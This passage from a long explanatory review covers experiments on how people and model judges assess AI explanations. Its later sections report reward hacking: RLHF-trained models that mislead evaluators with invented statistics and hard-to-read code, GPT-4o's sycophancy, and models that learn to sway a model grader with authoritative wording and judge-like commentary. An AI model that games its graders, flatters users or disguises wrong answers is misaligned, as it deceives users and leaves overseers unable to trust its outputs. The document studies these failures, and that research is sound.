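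On problems that people had no idea how to solve, the raw-trace group did slightly better than the two-sided group, with 58.9% correct judgements against 56.7%, and 43.9% false trust against 45.9%. Both groups did much better than the answer-only group, which got 46.7% right. Palod and colleagues still recommend two-sided explanations for people in this position.

The groups ranked differently when people said they knew the answer immediately. The answer-only group judged 80.0% correctly and the two-sided group 61.5%, perhaps because the arguments against an answer made people doubt something they knew. However, the two-sided figure may rest on as few as 13 judgements, and the researchers report no significance tests for any of these subgroups.

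### Why arguments on both sides might help

Someone who reads only an argument for an answer tends to look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites older psychological research in which considering the opposite possibility reduced this tendency. A two-sided explanation helps the reader do this by including arguments against the answer.

An opposing argument also gives the reader something to compare. A model can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so a favourable argument alone is little evidence that the answer is right. If the opposing argument is much weaker, that is some evidence for the answer. In the invoice example, if the second model added up the three items, its case against the printed total of $120 would include the correct sum of $110.

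In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people judge claims based on Wikipedia with help from ChatGPT. Some participants saw arguments for and against each claim, and the researchers asked how they had decided between them. Most often (41.8% of responses), they chose the more convincing argument. In another 26.9%, the two arguments agreed because ChatGPT had failed to make a case for the wrong side. For example, one false claim mentioned the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane*, but even the argument supporting the claim acknowledged that there had been several.

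An opposing argument can also fail to identify any actual error. In one example from Palod and colleagues, R1 evaluated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as treating an even function as odd, but none that R1 had made. Readers who know some calculus might notice this and feel reassured, but others would see only a list of ways to be wrong. This may be one reason the two-sided group accepted fewer right answers than the raw-trace group.

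The two-sided and answer-only groups both accepted 57.3% of answers, but more of the answers the two-sided group accepted were right, so it was not simply more suspicious of everything. Some of the improvement may have come from using a second model, DeepSeek-V3, to criticise R1's answer, because this also gives the reader a second opinion. Criticism from R1 itself might have been less useful, but the experiment did not test this.

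### Other tests of opposing arguments

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the one-sided explanation was right. ChatGPT's one-sided explanations were right 78% of the time, so two-sided explanations lowered accuracy overall. Only 16 participants saw each display, though each participant judged 20 claims.

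Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Everyone could chat with an AI model that was right on 75% of the questions. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. These people moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that second comparison. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better (73% against 69%), and neither group beat the model. The people who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329), so their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

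Letting the two sides answer each other may help more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments for three rounds. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while people who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started about ten points lower, so part of its gain may have been a return towards the average, and it ended not far above chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that people judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

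Reading opposing arguments did not help people answer difficult reading-comprehension questions in two experiments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer. People who had not read the full text did no better with the arguments than without them. The researchers added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but this did not help either.

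Two-sided explanations work only if the case for the truth is usually easier to make and easier for the reader to recognise. In 2023, ChatGPT sometimes failed to defend a false claim, which revealed that the claim was false. A more capable model might defend it as well as Parrish's human writers did, leaving the reader to choose between two good arguments.

### Why a company might not offer them

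In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people found the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the two-sided one, but they also accepted more wrong answers with it than with any other display. A company that tested these displays on its customers and chose the one they found most helpful would therefore choose the one-sided explanation.

Customers' preferences can be misleading even when they are choosing a format for checking. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong found that people's favourite of six formats was a plan followed by its execution. When the researchers planted an error, people located it in 57.1% of these traces, compared with 95.5% of plain step-by-step traces. People also reported errors in 19.2% of correct planned traces, compared with 7.7% of correct step-by-step traces. The experiment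 shows that preference is an unreliable guide, but it does not show that people prefer the worse format, because only 50 people took part and the planned format won by two votes.

Companies also have a more respectable reason not to show arguments against their models' answers. If a model is usually right, those arguments could lead users to make more mistakes overall. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong so that mistakes would be common enough to study, but a company hopes its model will do much better. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Readers of raw traces would then judge 72% of answers correctly, and readers of two-sided explanations 66%. With two-sided explanations, people would accept about 0.7 fewer wrong answers per 100 but reject about 6.6 more right ones. Accepting a wrong answer would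 have to be about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one for the two-sided explanations to be the better choice.

People would probably behave differently with a more reliable model, so these numbers are only illustrative. The trade could still be worth making for a hospital checking drug doses, where a mistake can kill someone and a second check takes a few minutes. A general chatbot would have to show arguments against thousands of good answers, and customers would notice these doubts long before they noticed the mistakes they had avoided.

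## Experiments with flawed reasoning, sources and private knowledge

An argument against an answer can stop a reader from accepting a mistake. A link to a source, a contradiction in the model's own text, or information that the reader has and the model lacks might also do so. Researchers have tested each of these, and have also planted errors in reasoning to see who notices them.

Researchers were studying whether explanations help people judge AI advice before reasoning models existed, and the early results were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that explanations had seemed to help only where the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people defer to it raised their scores. They gave 1,626 people tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were, such as judging whether a beer review was positive.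 Adding explanations to a display of the AI's confidence did not raise scores, because people became more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite evidence that even meaningless explanations can raise trust, including a 2019 study of "placebic" explanations by Malin Eiband and colleagues. But in the five studies reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI much easier than solving the maze.

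### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers stood alone, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the fact, when the researchers asked it why a given answer was correct. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and led to real pages that were mostly accurate.

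The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (the answer is no). Theta's wrong answers therefore often sounded more plausible than its right ones, and people who saw only the answer agreed with the wrong ones more often than with the right ones. The "correct overall" row below is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

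| Average result | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct overall (calculated) | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Rating of the justification for right answers (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification for wrong answers (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

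Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. The smaller increase could be due to chance, since a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent gives a range from a 2-point fall to an 11-point rise. The ratings are stronger evidence that readers could not tell good explanations from bad ones, because they rated explanations for false answers 5.51 and explanations for true answers 5.52.

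Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

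Links also made people more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 when they saw only the answer). Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources could therefore do harm by making an answer look trustworthy, but they didn't test such sources.

Three of ChatGPT's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which was not part of the experiment's design. The one about Brazil began with "yes" and then gave the country's population as about 213 million out of roughly 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Since only three questions produced contradictions, something else about those questions may explain part of the gap.

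A company would naturally treat such contradictions as defects. Correcting the answers benefits everyone, but only making the text consistent removes a warning that some readers were using. A summariser can also remove that warning by accident, as in the invoice example.

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them treated its explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, some of them because the explanations came in steps. Participants in this earlier study also opened sources far more often than the online participants did (64% of the time versus 26%), perhaps because they knew someone was studying them.

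### Errors planted in the reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, deliberately added errors to a model's reasoning. They showed 800 people one example each: a picture, a short description of a social situation, reasoning about it written by OpenAI's GPT-4V, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had checked the reasoning, then either left it unchanged or introduced one error by deleting a step that the verdict depended on, making one step contradict another, or adding a detail that was not in the picture or the description.

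For each situation, they prepared one version with the verdict human annotators had given and one with the opposite verdict. Each reader said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | When the verdict matched the annotators' | When it was the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
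| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaws to notice, probably because readers can point to a contradiction but not to a step that isn't there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. A trace that leaves out a hint the model used likewise gives readers nothing to point to.

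People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), and the correlation with trust was stronger (−0.45). Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the error rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7, and those who reported it at 3.30. Park and colleagues say that their results don't show that agreement causes people to pay less attention. The effect could also run the other way, since finding an error is a good reason to disagree.

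The last two columns of the table give a better test, because the researchers chose the verdict. Readers shown the opposite verdict reported more errors in all the reasoning, including reasoning with no planted error, but their ability to tell flawed reasoning from clean barely changed. For contradictions, the gap between the flawed and clean versions was 51 points with the annotators' verdict and 55 with the opposite one. For missing steps, the gap was 27 points with the annotators' verdict and 21 with the opposite one. Disagreement seems to have made people more willing to report errors but no better at finding them. Some of their complaints about clean reasoning may have been fair, since sound steps should not lead to a bad verdict.

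If a company asks its users to flag bad reasoning, many would therefore flag traces because they disagree with the conclusion, and few would flag a flawed trace that ends in a popular answer.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by swapping in words such as "possibly" or "definitely". Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone hardly changed their agreement or trust. A company that asked users only about trust would therefore miss that confident wording made them less likely to report errors.

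Models had trouble with missing steps too. Six models caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. A prompt that asked about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it also led to half of the clean reasoning being flagged.

It is less clear how common missing steps are in ordinary use. Park and colleagues report them in 56% to 68% of the reasoning they collected from these six models, including GPT-5.2. In their appendix, however, they report errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's reasoning, so the higher figures may be shares of the errors rather than of all the texts. People would probably notice errors less often in everyday use than in the study, because the researchers asked every reader whether there was an error and a chatbot does not.

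### Something the reader knows and the model doesn't

A reader who can't find the flaw in a model's reasoning may still have a good reason to reject its advice. For example, a manager who has met a job candidate knows things that aren't in the file. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge when they read an AI's reasoning.

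The 752 participants played hiring managers. They judged 40 candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the model had scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit. The researchers told them that the model did not have this score.

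The missing score was the most important one. A formula generated the correct decisions:

Log-odds of being hired = constant + 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × fit

Each extra point of fit therefore multiplied the odds of being hired by about 4.5 (e to the power 1.5), compared with 2.7 for a point of education.

| Average result | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
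| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, participant also knew fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone relied less on the model once they had information it lacked, but people who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less. The effect was small. In the second half, seeing the reasoning led people to side with the model on about one more candidate in every 20 to 25. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference.

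The smaller gains in accuracy are harder to interpret than the title suggests. In the first half, where agreeing with the model was usually sensible, the model's reasoning made people slightly more accurate, so they had less to gain in the second half. Their gain of 15.0 points instead of 18.2 reflects both this higher starting accuracy and a worse use of private knowledge, so it doesn't mean they finished 3.2 points behind.

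The "reasoning" that participants read was also a language model's rewrite of Gemini's text. The researchers had collected the original reasoning from Google's website and found it too long. For the extensive version, they asked the model for three reasons supporting the final decision, written in the first person "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they told the model to avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide". One of the rewritten texts opens with "When I look at our past hiring decisions, I notice a clear case" and argues steadily for rejection.

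Chen and colleagues had suggested that real reasoning might help readers because it contains self-checks and signs of doubt, but their rewriting left little opportunity for this. The experiment tested a one-sided explanation in the style of a trace, not raw traces. It may still be a fair test of what customers see, since AI companies also rework reasoning to suit readers.

### A sentence about certainty

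*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of an error with that of a claim of confidence. Each of the 68 participants read six answers to factual questions, with reasoning that was either sound or flawed. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing strong certainty, some with one expressing hesitancy, and some with neither. These sentences were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

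| Average result | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Claimed certainty | No claim | Admitted doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 94% | 86% | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) | 5.77 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |

Changing the sentence from doubt to certainty raised acceptance by 12 points, compared with 8 for correcting the reasoning. A company that wants more people to accept its model's answers could therefore gain at least as much from one line of text as from better reasoning, at a much lower cost.

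These results do not measure over-reliance, however. In the example given, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning first places the city in California and then on the Atlantic, but the answer stays the same. Readers who accepted the answer despite the reasoning were right. If the other questions worked this way, flawed reasoning led people to reject correct answers.

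Park and colleagues found no effect of tone on trust, which seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' result, but the two studies presented tone differently. Park and colleagues scattered confident words through the text and showed each reader only one version. Sun and colleagues used an explicit statement and showed every reader all three kinds, which made the contrast hard to miss.

Participants saw the reasoning at once, after a short delay, or only when they pressed a button. When they saw it made no significant difference to trust or acceptance. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, such as the one Tan and colleagues found for delays.

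Several people commented that they wanted reasoning in separate steps so they could see where an answer went wrong. One became "more wary" when the answer looked right but the reasoning pointed to a different one.

### Six layouts for the same solution

Lim and colleagues, whose finding about people's favourite format is in the previous section, tested whether a step-by-step layout helps people find mistakes. They prompted GPT-5 to solve each of 140 maths, logic and factual problems in six formats, and kept the 27 problems it got right in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked 50 participants, recruited from university classes, to look for errors and rate the formats.

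| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
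| General template, then applied | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

The plain steps did best on every measure except overall preference. People found fewer errors in the formats with a plan or template, possibly because they had to read the added text before reaching the place where the error might be.

The survey by Lim and colleagues gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that people's preferences diverge sharply from their performance. When asked which format made errors easiest to notice, participants most often chose plain steps (16 of 50 people). When asked which made errors easiest to pin down, they most often chose the series of smaller questions (13 people). People located the most errors in those two formats. Participants judged fairly well when the question was narrow, but their general favourite was misleading. A company could therefore ask users in which version they could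 find a mistake, instead of which version they liked.

The false alarms are weak evidence because each person made at most one judgement per format, so the percentages imply no more than three false alarms for plain steps and five for the planned format. The comparison of located errors is stronger evidence but not quite fair, because only the last two formats had errors planted in the factual problems. None of these solutions was GPT-5's raw trace.

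### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the most useful account of why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. They reject the idea that over-reliance is an unavoidable bias. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. A simplified version, for a check that would catch any error, is:

Check if c < q × L

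Here c is the cost of checking, q is the chance that the answer is wrong, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. If a model is wrong one time in ten and a mistake would cost $30, checking is worth up to $3 of the reader's time. When checking takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will sensibly skip it.

The maze studies fit this account. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. On hard ones they reduced it, because following the explanation was much less work than finding the way out. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no benefit because they used explanations that were nearly as hard to check as the task was to do. To check an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, for example, you have to read the passage.

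A reader doesn't know q and has to estimate it from what is on the screen. A harmful explanation can lower that estimate through fluent steps or a claim of certainty without making the answer more likely to be right, and then even an easy check no longer seems worthwhile. A good explanation lowers c. The same explanation can do both, and Kim's experiment hints at this. People opened sources slightly less often when there was also an explanation to read (22.1% against 27.9% for wrong answers), although the overall difference fell just short of significance.

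An easy check helps only if it tests whether the answer is true. In the hiring experiment, a participant could compare the reasoning with the ten past decisions in a few seconds and find every sentence accurate. The participant would still miss the problem, because the reasoning was about education and experience, and the recommendation was wrong when the candidate's personality fit outweighed them. A source or a printed sum is more useful because it lets the reader check the answer more directly. Two-sided explanations can do the same if the opposing case contains a real error that the reader can confirm.

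In Kim's table, sources alone gave the highest accuracy when Theta was wrong. Adding an explanation raised the ratings for justification, so a company choosing between these designs by user satisfaction would favour showing both. Showing both might also be the right choice. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved as they did in the experiment, they would have answered about 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. But they would have gained those correct answers by deferring more to a model that was usually right, and they would have caught fewer of its mistakes.

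## Training on human approval: answers that convince when wrong

In the reading experiments, people accepted many wrong answers, but their verdicts had no effect on the model. In RLHF, the model learns to raise a score based on verdicts like these. It can do so by being right more often or by making its wrong answers harder to reject.

### Two ways to raise approval

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and readers accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then:

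Approval = (0.60 × 0.80) + (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.68

If training raises accuracy to 65%, approval rises to 69.5%. If training leaves accuracy unchanged but makes wrong answers convincing enough that readers accept 70% of them, approval rises to 76%. To reach 76% through accuracy alone, the model would have to answer about 87% of the questions correctly.

Write a for accuracy, r for the share of right answers that readers accept, and w for the share of wrong answers they accept:

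Approval = a × r + (1 − a) × w

An extra point of accuracy adds r − w points of approval, which is 0.3 here. An extra point of w, the approval rate for wrong answers, adds 1 − a, or 0.4. Making wrong answers more convincing is therefore most effective, compared with improving accuracy, when the model is often wrong and readers can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, as on a hard task. If the model were right 95% of the time, each extra point of w would add only 0.05 points, and improving accuracy would raise approval more.

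As a model gets better at convincing readers of wrong answers, improving its accuracy also raises approval less. Once readers accept 70% of wrong answers, r − w falls to 0.1, and an extra point of accuracy raises approval by only a third as much as before.

Reinforcement learning favours either of these routes if it scores well. On a problem the model can't yet solve, all of its responses are wrong, so the only difference a grader can reward is how right they look. This can happen without the developer or the model planning to deceive anyone. But the formula doesn't account for how easily a model learns each route, and if accuracy is much easier to improve, training may mostly improve accuracy.

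### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models and measured whether they learned to give correct answers or just convincing ones. One model read passages of about 5,000 tokens on average, chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for algorithm problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

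People are too slow to score every output during training, so the researchers used three substitutes:

- **Reading, task-specific reward.** A reward model imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments.
- **Reading, general reward.** A reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models.
- **Programming reward.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

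Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Result | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
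|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy hardly changed. The last row, the false-positive rate, is w in the formula, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

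After training, the evaluators' usual checks were less effective against the model's wrong answers. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, the arguments defended the same option throughout and used invented or selectively chosen evidence more convincingly. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

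Training on approval made the programs harder to read. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on running tests, which the programs passed. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout let an evaluator see that it missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% but was more persuasive. The evaluator could not follow the code, wrote three tests, and accepted the program when it passed all three.

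Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the same questions. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose far less than under the approval rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this was partly because the reward did not depend on the arguments, which remained unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. A company comparing the two reading models by customer approval could easily have chosen the less accurate one. The next section covers an attempt to avoid this choice by rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

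### The missing stories

The reading results are weaker than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two faults in the experiment's code that the original paper doesn't mention. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. GPT-4o judged this too little to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases.

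A grader that has never seen the passage accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The gap r − w in the formula is therefore close to zero, and greater accuracy adds almost nothing to the reward. The model also couldn't have improved its accuracy much, because the cut had usually removed the evidence. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for it regardless of the question.

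They then gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

This is good evidence that a better-informed grader can make RLHF teach accuracy, but Chandna and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the missing text was the only cause of the original failure. When they cut the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. They conclude that reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing the task better, had already disappeared. But they counted only cases where the reward rose and accuracy fell, which excludes a model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed at chance. They tested one of the three set-ups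 and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

An earlier version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they withheld the passage on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long document either, and because cutting long inputs is common when computing power is short. They still call the deception unintended, since they never rewarded it directly. The point about time is reasonable, since someone who asks a chatbot about a long report usually hasn't read it and is in much the same position as the reward model. But the chatbot has normally received the whole report, so it can become more accurate, which the model in the experiment mostly couldn't.

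A commenter on the same post summarised the remaining result as "if you implement buggy RLHF, you might get a misleading model". This summary is fair for the reading task but too harsh for programming. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged dense code. But the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

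The programming results also fit the second route closely. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at about 35%. If 65% of programs were wrong, and the share of these that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points, wrong programs alone would account for about 12 of the 14.3 points that approval gained in Wen and colleagues' study.

The effect depends on a weak reward. It shrank when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, and accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues gave the grader the missing text. But the weak reward used for programming was realistic. Its scores correlated with human evaluators' judgments almost as strongly (0.59) as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness correlated with them (0.49).

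In these experiments, the graders scored answers, arguments and programs. The original reading model chose its answer before writing its argument, so the argument was an after-the-fact explanation. Neither team tested whether approval training makes a reasoning trace misleading.

### ChatGPT's thumbs-up

Chandna and colleagues limit their criticism to feedback from paid annotators and accept that feedback from users has already caused problems in real products. OpenAI had such a problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

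ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered it useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes that users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

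A user who presents a bad business plan may immediately give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises it, and may not learn that the advice was bad until months later, long after the vote has entered the training data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model, and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, as they would be if training had produced replies that users liked. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about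 behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI called its explanation of the episode an early assessment and listed changes involving memory and fresher data among the possible causes, so the effect of the votes alone is unknown. The fault was also agreeableness, rather than the false evidence and unreadable code seen in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In both cases, the graders were better at judging whether they liked a response than whether it was right.

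GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, so the votes did not affect a reasoning trace. If users voted on a reply with a reasoning summary above it, one vote would cover both, and the company could not tell whether users were judging the answer or the summary.

### Graders that are models

Companies also use language models to grade answers in training and testing. A model can grade millions of answers without getting tired, but plausible text can sway it too.

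Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*). For each image, question and answer, they varied only the accompanying explanation. Without an explanation, the models accepted 57.6% of wrong answers and 76.7% of right ones. With step-by-step reasoning, the models accepted 71.4% of wrong answers and 88.3% of right ones.

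Adding the reasoning raised overall approval of the same answers from about 66% to 79%. The judges' accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56% and 57% depending on the kind of explanation. A little under half of the answers were right, and accepting more of those offset most of the harm from accepting more wrong ones. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would hardly notice that the judges had become much easier to satisfy.

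The researchers tried 41 rhetorical techniques, which on average worked no better than a plain justification. The techniques lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for the plain justification. Generic text with no specific content made judges slightly stricter. A company can therefore influence such a judge with a relevant explanation, even if it isn't manipulative.

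Newer or larger models were not always safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, but Luna accepted more of them on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the problem first, helped on average but not for every model.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested what happens when training exploits a model grader. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution reached the right answer, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

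The judge had the full problem, so this experiment avoided the missing-text fault. Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of about 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and a weaker judge failed sooner. The trained model's wrong solutions used authoritative language, skipped steps and included commentary written as if by the judge. The model had learned to write solutions that the unchanged judge checked less carefully, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

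Asking for solutions in numbered steps did not prevent this. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, although in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, plain steps had helped people find mistakes. The judge was exploited faster when it compared two solutions, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do, than when it judged one at a time.

Accuracy improved more in another version, in which the same model also learned to criticize its own solutions and earned whatever share of the votes the solution lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with a program that checked the final answers. The setup resembles the two-sided explanations in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, but here the critic had its own incentive to persuade. It won almost every argument by writing at length until the researchers imposed a word limit. They had also told it to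 confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did.

### When the grader reads the trace

The judge in the maths experiment saw only the model's solution, not its hidden reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges the reasoning traces. The table covers 500 factual questions, of which Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model answered 23.2% correctly. The percentages are calculated from the published error counts.

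| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
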